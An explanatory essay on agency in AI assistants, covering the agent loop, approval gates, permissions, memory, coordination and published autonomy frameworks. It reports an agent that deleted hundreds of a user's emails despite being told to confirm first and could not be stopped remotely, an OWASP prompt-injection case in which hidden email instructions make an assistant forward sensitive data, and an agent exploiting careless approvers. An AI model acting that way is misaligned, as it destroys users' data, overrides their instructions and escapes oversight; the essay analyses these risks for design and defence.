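# Agency as an adjustable property of AI assistants: autonomy, source access, memory and coordination

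## What agency is and which parts of it can be set

An AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person. Its agency is its capacity to pursue a goal by acting. Part of this capacity comes from the model's training. The rest depends on how the assistant is deployed: how far it goes before a person decides anything, what it may read, what it may change, what it keeps for later, and whether it works with other agents. A developer, a deploying organisation or a user can adjust each of these settings without changing the model.

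A user pastes an invitation into a chat window and asks a model for a polite refusal. The model writes three sentences, the user copies them into a mail program, and nothing else happens. The next week, the user connects the same model, without any retraining, to a mailbox and a calendar and leaves it running overnight. By morning it has sorted eighty messages, answered twelve of them, moved a dentist appointment and saved a note that the user dislikes meetings before ten.

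Companies already sell assistants that can work overnight. According to Engadget's *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks*, Google's Gemini Spark keeps working while the subscriber's phone and laptop are off, and can summarise a week of mail and add appointments to a calendar. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Meta's Muse find an overlooked message, draft a reply and send it after they had edited it together.

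Engineers would call the overnight version an agent, a word with no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the user's absence. Anthropic's are systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, so the test is who picks the next step. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and settled on a plainer one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition is practical because it leaves open how long the loop runs unattended, what the tools can reach and whether anything is kept afterwards, all of which a deployer can set.

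### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A mail assistant can run on the same pattern. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. A tool is a function that the harness can run for the model, such as "search the mailbox" or "create a calendar entry". The model responds to the prompt with either a final reply to the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply.

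Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange lunch with a colleague this week. The model requests a mailbox search for the colleague's name, and the harness returns four messages, one of which mentions that she is away until Wednesday. The model then requests the calendar for Thursday and Friday, requests a draft message proposing Thursday, and tells the user that the draft is ready. This example takes three tool calls, but Bolin notes that Codex could make hundreds in a single turn.

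The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness either runs the tool or does not. The model also retains nothing between queries, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. Beyond its training, the model can use only what fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text that one query can hold, including both input and output. This text is measured in tokens, the fragments into which software splits it before the model reads it. When a long job approaches the limit, Codex compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. A session is one continuous run that starts with a fresh context window. When it ends, the assistant loses anything that has not been stored elsewhere.

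Some products that use a language model have no such loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the order of the steps. A script that passes each new message to a model for a summary and files the result is a workflow, even if it runs all night. Anthropic advises developers to choose the simplest design that works, partly because errors can compound in an agent, where a wrong reading at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

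### Where each setting enters the loop

Autonomy is the extent to which an assistant's designers let it act without its user's involvement, a definition that follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Designers can set it at several points in the loop. The user's message may start the loop, or a timer or incoming email may start it with nobody present. A cap on the number of cycles may end it. In between, the designer can place an approval gate, where the assistant must wait for a decision before it acts. The natural place for the gate is after the model has requested a tool call and before the harness runs it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step however good the output looks, from an escalation, which happens when the agent judges that it should not go on and is therefore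 only as reliable as that judgment.

A gate is also different from an instruction to be careful. The inbox prompt recommended in Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* ends with an instruction to send nothing without approval, but by itself that instruction is only text in the context window. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to her mail, to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that she instead watched it rapidly delete her inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails and adds that her attempts to stop the agent remotely failed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relays Yue's explanation that the inbox was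 large enough to trigger compaction, which apparently lost the instruction. This is her own reconstruction, and she said she had not figured out every part of the episode. But the mechanism is plausible, since a compacted conversation contains only what the compaction kept. A delete function that required a click to run would have waited for one even if the instruction was lost.

Source access determines which information an assistant may read, such as text the user supplies, private files, the web and live systems. The harness controls this access through what it places in the context and which reading tools it offers. Most of an inbox is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the assistant's user or operator could have written. Such text can carry a prompt injection, which is a set of hidden instructions that the assistant follows as if its user had given them. This works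 because the user's request and a stranger's e-mail arrive in the same context window. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should have, but a label can only influence what the model produces and does not block a tool call.

Action rights determine what the assistant may change outside the conversation, such as messages, calendar entries, files or payments. They depend on which tools the assistant has and on the credentials behind those tools, and they can differ between tools. In Codex, for example, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits file and network access) covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

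Willison points out that the growing prompt already works as short-term memory within a session. Memory as a setting means information that the assistant stores in one session and uses in a later one. Willison expects developers to build it from additional tools. Two would be enough, one to write a note and one to retrieve it. Next month, the overnight assistant would use the second tool to retrieve its note about early meetings, which would enter the loop as a line of text in a new context window.

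Coordination is the exchange of messages, tasks or shared state between agents. An agent's loop can treat another agent as a tool, sending it a request and getting back a result. An orchestrator is an agent that hands out parts of a task, and a subagent carries out one part. The mail assistant might have a subagent compare train times. This arrangement complicates the definition of autonomy, because Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, a subagent that asks its orchestrator before every step has low autonomy, even though no person has decided anything.

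The settings describe different aspects of one loop, and a single piece of software can affect several of them. For example, *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of personal agents, describes a background process that both updates stored information and initiates contact with the user, and examines it under both memory and proactivity. Deployers can still change the settings separately. Codex allows a change of sandbox or approval mode mid-conversation without a change of model. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) compared four agents that differed only in one file of operating rules, which set autonomy high or low and memory full or absent. The agent with high autonomy and full memory asked questions at a rate of 18.56%, against 7.81% for a control agent. The agent with low autonomy and no memory was active in the most communities, 11 against the control's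 8, which is surprising given its cautious configuration. The study ran only one agent for each combination, so its figures cannot separate the effect of a setting from chance, but its design shows how one setting can be varied while the others are held fixed.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

An assistant's capability, permission and autonomy are different properties that are easy to confuse. Capability is how well the model performs tasks, regardless of what it is allowed to do. Permission is what the assistant may read and change, meaning its source access and action rights. Autonomy is how much it does without being asked. A model that could write a flawless resignation letter has that capability whether or not it is allowed to send the letter. An assistant that is allowed to send it may or may not have to wait for its user before doing so.

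Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from the reach of its tools, which they call "agency", a narrower use of the word. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision has a great deal of autonomy, but it has little reach if its only tool is a calculator. An agent with many tools may still ask its user for feedback before it proceeds. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a level of autonomy for a given model and set of tools, and that evaluators should therefore measure autonomy separately from the capability that most benchmarks test.

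In the Muse review, Google's Gemini and Muse could both read the reviewer's email, but they differed in who started the work. Gemini tended to engage with his Gmail and documents when he asked, while Muse runs constantly and looks for things to do. The two also run on different models, so the comparison illustrates the difference in initiative but doesn't isolate its effect.

Distinguishing the three matters most when something goes wrong, because each needs a different fix. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes an assistant that summarises incoming mail using a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user, and hidden instructions in the message lead the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP says the developer can prevent this by using an extension that can only read mail, logging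 in to the mail service with read-only credentials, or requiring the user to review every draft and press "send". The first two remedies reduce permission, and the third reduces autonomy.

None of the three needs a better model, but they fail differently. Without a sending function, the assistant cannot mail the contents to anyone, but the injected instruction still reaches the model and might distort the summary. Manual review keeps the sending function and relies on the user to notice a strange recipient.

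OWASP (2026) has since revised the list of risks that includes that guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while prompt injection stayed first. The ranking partly measures what practitioners worry about, and few incidents of prompt injection have been recorded.

### A mail-and-calendar assistant and its levels

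The overnight assistant can stand at many combinations of levels, and each combination is a configuration. The table gives three levels for every setting.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starts only on request; the user approves each step | Works through the inbox alone; waits at a gate before it sends, deletes or accepts | Starts on a timer or a new message; the user reads a log afterwards |
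| Source access | Text the user pastes in | The user's own mailbox and calendar | Also shared files, the web and live systems such as airline bookings |
| Action rights | None outside the conversation | Drafts, labels and private calendar entries | Sends mail, invites other people, deletes permanently, pays |
| Memory | Nothing survives the session | A short file of preferences that the user can read and edit | Records of people, messages and past tasks that the assistant writes and revises itself |
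| Coordination | Works alone | Hands parts of a task to its own subagents | Also negotiates with other people's assistants |

The levels are coarse. Safin and Balta use five for autonomy and five for what a system can perceive and affect, and *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts persistence into absent, session-only, file-based and more structured forms. Levels in the same column are also not equivalent, since "middle" memory is not as risky, or as useful, as "middle" action rights. The chat that produced the polite refusal is in the left-hand column in every row. An assistant that reads the mailbox all night and leaves only a written briefing combines high autonomy with the lowest action rights.

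The boundary between middle and high action rights separates reversible actions, whose effects someone can easily undo, from the rest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades a draft e-mail as fully reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a more precise test, which is whether the software can restore the previous state from a recent snapshot without outside help. A private calendar entry passes, but a sent e-mail or meeting invitation fails because other people have received it. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorises it, so a user's approval does not make a sent e-mail any easier to recall.

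Permissions can also be much narrower than a level in a table. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends that an authorisation specify an object, a purpose and a duration. For example, a user might allow the mail assistant to move internal meetings to clear Thursday afternoon, with the permission expiring at the end of the week.

### Goal-directedness and generality

Some parts of agency are not in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, causal influence on the world), goal complexity and generality. A deployer can adjust autonomy and efficacy, at least partly, through gates and action rights. The complexity of the goals a system can handle and the range of tasks it can take on depend mainly on the model. Other published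 schemes divide agency differently, but several include properties like these last two.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about an outcome. A user can give the mail assistant a goal, such as an empty inbox by Monday, and can withdraw it. But training, more than permissions, determines how persistently the assistant pursues that goal, including whether it reports a failed tool call or tries another route. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) counts preference rigidity, goal persistence and independent operation among the dimensions of agency, and treats all three as separate from intelligence. Independent operation is close to autonomy and can be limited with gates and timers, but the harness has no equivalent control for persistence. Instructions can shift persistence a little, and Yue had deleted every line she could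 find that told her agent to be proactive, but a deployer who wants a markedly different disposition has to retrain the model or choose another. Whether a strongly goal-directed model can weaken the settings meant to limit it is a separate question.

Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can perform. AlphaGo, one of the systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, plays Go, and no configuration would get it to answer mail. The language model behind a mail assistant, however, can probably also write software and summarise contracts, and confining it to a mailbox doesn't remove its other skills. If someone later adds a tool that runs code, the assistant can use those skills immediately, without further training.

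## How agency has been divided into dimensions

### Automation research before language models

Engineers were adjusting the parts of automation separately long before there were AI assistants built on language models. An early scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a machine that acts alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different level.

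In *AI as Design Material*, a lecture for a university course on interaction design, Mutlu applies the model to Google Maps. Maps collects positions and traffic data and calculates the route almost entirely by itself, so Mutlu puts acquisition and analysis at level 8 or 9. Decision is at level 4, because Maps suggests a route and the driver can pick another. Action is at 1 or 2, because the driver drives. An average of the four would fall between 5 and 6, but no part of Maps works at those levels, where a machine acts once a human approves (level 5) or unless a human vetoes (level 6).

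In a mail assistant, the four functions are fetching messages, working out which ones matter, choosing a response and sending it. An assistant that drafts replies but doesn't send them rates high on the first three and low on the fourth.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effect on the human operator: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. These criteria suit a control room, where an operator works with one system and handles one task after another. The model therefore has no function for keeping information between tasks or interacting with other machines.

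Later researchers have questioned how well such models predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe behaviour in complex systems, where predictions and observations often differ. This is a serious problem for forecasting complacency from a table of levels. It matters less for the division into functions, since a designer can still automate the route calculation and leave the steering to the driver.

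### Two lists from 2023

Once language models could browse and run code, researchers began to ask a different question, namely which properties make a system more of an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, were trying to anticipate harms, and they used the word "agency" deliberately to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They avoided a yes-or-no definition and listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

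- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

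The list draws on principal-agent theory, a branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal delegates a job to an agent without specifying the method, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf, sometimes for a long time. Chan and colleagues illustrate differences in agency with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and its user would no longer choose which papers were relevant.

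Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off the list. They consider it closest to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three characteristics, and think the word combines things that are better kept separate. Their example is a factory robot that runs for long periods without an operator but affects only the product in front of it. They say this robot is autonomous but does not have agency.

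*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, still uses the same four characteristics to explain what is new about agents' risks. An agent could attack a website directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by deploying malicious code it wrote.

The second list comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper divides "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. A system that answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a classifier that only sorts texts into those subjects. A program that plays any board game expertly can handle greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than a rule-based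 phone menu. A car that can drive itself under some conditions has more independent execution than an ordinary car.

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from both task performance and generality, but their components make the distinction hard to maintain. One component, goal complexity, includes the range of goals a system could achieve, which is close to what others call generality. Another, independent execution, is the extent to which a system can *reliably* achieve its goals with limited supervision, so its definition already includes performance.

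They also note that developers were raising these scores without building a new model. Browser access helps with adaptability, and a tool for running code helps with independent execution. On this account, an agent's scores already depend partly on the tools its deployer connects.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the most detailed scheme of this kind, with a scale from 0 to 5 for each of four dimensions. They adapted the autonomy scale from the six levels engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The table paraphrases three of the scales, with "principal" again meaning whoever the agent acts for.

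| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of related tasks, such as board games |
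| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive skills |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight for the others | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
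| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain goal complexity by comparing a goal to a maze, which gets harder as its paths lengthen and its junctions multiply. Constraints also add difficulty, so "empty my inbox" is a simpler goal than "empty my inbox without deleting anything a client sent". They suggest roughly measuring complexity by comparing the length of the tasks a system can complete with the effort they take a person.

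The fourth dimension, efficacy, depends on how much the agent can change its environment (nothing, a little, a substantial amount or nearly everything) and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is self-contained and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it moves or alters tangible objects itself. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. An agent with a small impact scores E.1 in a simulated environment, and each step up in impact or environment adds one point, up to E.5 for near-total control of a physical environment.

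Very different agents can therefore share a score of E.3, including one with total control of a simulation, one with substantial influence through human intermediaries, and a weak robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic, and accept that its weights may need adjusting and that speed or reversibility could be added. They also mention empowerment as a possible measure of how much an agent can change. It runs from 0 to 1 and captures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. An agent that only observes would score close to 0, and the top band would begin at about two thirds. However, empowerment doesn't measure how much the environment matters to people, which is the other half of efficacy.

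The three environments also leave out the one where a mail assistant works. An e-mail that the assistant sends itself reaches its recipient with no human intermediary, so the environment is not mediated in the sense defined, and sending it involves no tangible object either. This omission matters because letting an assistant send messages, rather than only draft them, is one of the most consequential steps a deployer can take. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise this step in their text, contrasting a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. But an assistant with substantial influence scores E.3 in a mediated environment even if its user sends every message by hand, and the matrix has no obvious place for an assistant that sends them itself.

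### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four scores into an "agentic profile" and give profiles for four systems: AlphaGo, the Go program introduced earlier; ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chat model from 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with access to tools such as a browser; and Waymo, a self-driving taxi.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
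|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, though people start and end the games and deal with technical faults, and Claude carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. They differ by two points on efficacy because AlphaGo's moves change only the state of a game, while Claude can operate a computer. More autonomy would not close that gap, because AlphaGo would still affect only the game even if it started its own games.

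Claude and Waymo have the same level of goal complexity. Waymo has to balance speed, safety and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic law, and Claude can coordinate several objectives over a long task. Waymo is one level higher on autonomy, since it drives without a human at the controls, and one level higher on efficacy, since its mistakes happen on a road. But it is one level lower on generality, because it can only drive. The two systems therefore can't be ranked overall. Adding up the scores would put Waymo ahead by 14 to 13, but the levels are ranks, so a level of generality isn't necessarily worth the same as a level of efficacy.

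ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude have the same generality score but differ on every other dimension. Claude has tools that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks, but it is also a different model, so the differences don't show the effect of tools alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute Claude's higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning. Profiling one model with and without its tools would better isolate their effect.

The scores also depend on the assessor's judgment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a GC.3, the level at which a system breaks a complex goal into subgoals, but add that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough, so another assessor might reasonably choose GC.2.

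A system's profile can change while its underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect access to outside knowledge to raise goal complexity because the system can update its picture of the world, and they expect memory to raise it because the system can carry out a plan over time. A deployer therefore has some influence on goal complexity, although it depends mainly on the model. Integrating an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users raises its efficacy sharply, even if no single user notices a difference.

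### Separating supervision from reach

Feng and colleagues use only two dimensions, autonomy and agency, and define agency narrowly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. By "intention" they mean any impetus for an action. Of their two contrasting agents, described earlier, the unsupervised calculator agent has high autonomy and low agency, while the agent with many tools that asks for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

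Feng and colleagues' calculator agent and Chan and colleagues' factory robot are both examples against measuring agency by how long a system runs unsupervised, but they are limited in different ways. The robot's actions affect only the intended product, while the calculator agent has few tools. Feng and colleagues' example of what it lacks is the ability to browse the web, which is a way of reading. Their "agency" therefore combines what an agent may read with what it may change, although a deployer can grant these separately. Safin and Balta's ladder of access and action covers both in more detail.

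Feng and colleagues defend the separation with a thought experiment. They imagine asking an agent with a fixed model and set of tools, working on an ordinary computer, for a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They vary only the user's role, through five levels from operator to observer. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. Two levels up, the agent draws up the plan and consults the user about it. The example shows that autonomy can vary on its own, but not whether a given level of autonomy is equally safe with every set of tools.

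In its 2025 guidance for developers securing applications, OWASP divides an assistant's reach further and traces excessive agency to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality is what the assistant's extensions can do. A developer who wants an assistant to read documents might install a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them, or leave an extension from an early trial in place. Permissions are what other systems allow those extensions to do. An extension meant only to read a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Autonomy is excessive when a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, goes ahead without confirmation.

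Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse because limiting either one can stop the same action. If the document extension has a delete function but logs in with a read-only account, the model can request a deletion, but the document store will reject it. If the account can delete but the extension has no delete function, the model can't request a deletion through that extension. The second arrangement is more fragile because any other extension that uses the account also has permission to delete.

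OWASP's scheme also differs from the others because whether agency is "excessive" depends on the job the system has to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead place a system on a scale. An assistant that answers mail needs a send function, but the same function is excessive in one that only summarises mail. Two assistants with identical extensions, accounts and gates can therefore differ in whether OWASP would call their agency excessive.

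### How the schemes map onto the settings

Lassiter and Bent, whose survey of definitions appeared earlier, come closest to including memory. They propose evaluating agents on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The table shows where each scheme covers the settings a deployer can adjust. Source access and action rights share a column because most of the schemes combine reading with acting.

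| Scheme | Autonomy | Source access and action rights | Memory | Coordination | Dimensions left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Levels of decision and action | Acquisition, but only who gathers the information | None | None | Analysis |
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact; partly underspecification | Directness of impact, for actions only | None | None | Goal-directedness; long-term planning |
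| Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution | Environmental complexity, in part | None | None | Goal complexity; adaptability |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Efficacy, for actions only | None; memory raises goal complexity | None | Goal complexity; generality |
| Feng and colleagues | Autonomy | "Agency", for reading and acting together | None | Only in that a user may be an AI | None |
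| OWASP | Excessive autonomy | Excessive functionality and permissions | None | A compromised agent as a trigger | None |
| Lassiter and Bent | Autonomy | Environmental interaction, in part | Temporal coherence, in part | None | Learning and adaptation; goal-directed behaviour |

Every scheme covers autonomy in some form, although several use another name for it. Every scheme also has an entry in the shared column for access and action rights, but the schemes cover source access much less consistently than those entries suggest. In Parasuraman and colleagues' model, a high level of acquisition means that the machine does the gathering, whether from a single folder or from everything its user has ever written. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as the ability to perceive an environment and have an effect on it, but their levels grade only the effect. An assistant that can read one message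 and one that can read ten years of mail get the same level if they can only observe. That difference might be the most important one for a deployer who is worried about privacy.

Memory is covered only in part, by temporal coherence, which is the ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. This describes how well a system uses the information it has. An assistant could store every message its user ever received and still lack coherence because it contradicts itself from one day to the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as something that changes an assistant's profile, so their scheme can show that memory makes an assistant more capable of long plans. It can't record what the assistant keeps, for how long, or who can correct it.

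These schemes leave out coordination for a more basic reason. Each describes one system at a time, and an exchange between agents isn't a property of any single agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list coordination failures and collusion between agents among the problems that governance has to address, but profiling each agent separately would not reveal either. OWASP mentions a compromised peer agent only as one possible trigger of a damaging action. It may partly be leaving the topic to a separate top ten for agentic applications, which its latest list of language-model risks cross-references (OWASP, 2026).

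The other failure is that some dimensions mix what a system can do with what its deployer lets it do. Suppose a company replaces the model in the overnight mail assistant with a more reliable one and also adds an approval gate before every message. By Shavit and colleagues' definition, the better model raises independent execution and the gate lowers it, so the two changes could leave the assistant's score the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, and their levels describe what a system "can" do alone. It is unclear whether the gate lowers that capacity or only prevents its use. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the gate lowers autonomy and the change of model doesn't affect it.

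An example from Shavit and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They point out that the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it buy anything. These are failures of capability, autonomy and permission respectively, and someone who knew only that the assistant had a high degree of independent execution could not tell which to fix.

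## Autonomy: how much the assistant does before a person decides

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their thought experiment about a study of generative AI's economic impact can also show how each level affects how errors are discovered. Suppose the research agent makes one mistake, recording a consultancy's forecast of productivity gains as a measurement.

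A user acting as an operator plans the research and does most of it. The agent summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. It does nothing until the user invokes it or accepts a suggestion, so the user can stop the work by not asking for more. If the agent summarises a consultancy's report incorrectly, the user probably has the report open and can catch the mistake within a minute. It is harder to notice when the agent makes a choice that belongs to the user, such as which of two data sources to trust. Feng and colleagues list how to detect such choices reliably as an open question for developers.

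An agent acting as a collaborator drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. Both add findings to a shared document, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. The mistaken forecast stays in the document until the user reads that passage or notices that the data contradict it. Dividing the work also creates new failures. The user may delegate something the agent does badly, especially before learning its weaknesses, and the agent may be in the middle of a long job when the user needs it.

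When the user acts as a consultant, the agent plans the research and carries it out over a longer period. It asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to edit its output or take over. The user can catch the mistake during a consultation if the agent asks about that source. A badly timed question gets a less useful answer, and a late correction can require a lot of rework because the agent may already have based its research questions on the forecast.

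The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or needs permission for an action. In the example, it requests login details for a database and a key for an analysis tool, and asks the user to confirm the report's format. None of these requests concerns the forecast, so the user could consider each one carefully and still receive a report with the mistake in it. Feng and colleagues also worry that a disengaged user will approve requests without thinking, and that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

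A user in the observer role can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch. The agent makes every decision, works around obstacles and delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user may not discover a wrong number until the agent has built a whole analysis on it, and the off switch can't correct it because it ends the entire job. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed environments and for information so complicated that human intervention would introduce errors.

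In this example, discovering a mistake late does little harm as long as someone checks the report before relying on it. It would do much more harm if the agent had been emailing its findings to clients, because that is hard to reverse. Developers can choose a different level of autonomy for each deployment, and Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

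### Whether risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that agents pose more risk to people as users give them more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. To reach their conclusion, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They judged how each value fares across five levels of autonomy, from a model that only produces text to one that writes and runs new code.

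Some risks come from the model itself and exist at every level of autonomy, but more autonomy amplifies them. If a chat model gives a wrong answer, a person may notice before acting on it. An agent may use the same answer to choose the wrong tool, and its later steps then depend on the result. Mitchell and colleagues add that people design guardrails for the situations they foresee, while a more autonomous agent can create processes outside those guardrails. Individually harmless steps can also combine into something harmful. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse, because people are less likely to check a system that is usually right.

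Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits also grow with autonomy, including efficiency and how much an agent can help. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, to no agents at all.

A simple calculation helps to test the argument. Suppose an agent takes *n* actions, a share *p* of which are harmful. A reviewer stops a share *c* of the harmful actions before they take effect, and each of the others does an average amount of damage *s*. The expected harm is then:

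n × p × (1 − c) × s

Removing the reviewer reduces *c* to zero. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises, as Mitchell and colleagues claim, but how much it rises depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer was catching. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer catches nine, removing the reviewer raises the number of harmful actions that go through from one to ten. If the reviewer catches only one, the number rises from nine to ten. The formula leaves out errors that cause other errors, and including them would strengthen the case made by Mitchell and colleagues. But they do not measure *c*, and without a measurement no one can know how much protection a particular approval gate provides.

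Several of their examples depend more on *s*, the damage an action can do. They describe an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. A closely supervised assistant with the account password might do this after one careless click, but an assistant that works unattended all night and can only write a briefing could not. Their scale also combines supervision with reach, since its top level depends on whether the model can create and run code. A coding agent can do that even if its user approves every command, and Feng and colleagues would say that such an agent has little autonomy. The argument is therefore more convincing when applied to agents with both less supervision and greater reach than when applied to autonomy alone.

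Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Human judgement prevented a disaster, but those people had independent evidence to consult. A user who sees only the text of a command and a button to approve it has much less evidence to judge by.

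### How much autonomy people give Claude Code

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by how much help it needs from a user to reach a chosen success rate on test tasks. The agent would try the tasks alone, then with increasing help, and one that succeeds alone would count as fully autonomous. But the help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, whereas they define autonomy by how developers design the agent to work. The procedure also doesn't measure how much freedom people give agents in ordinary use.

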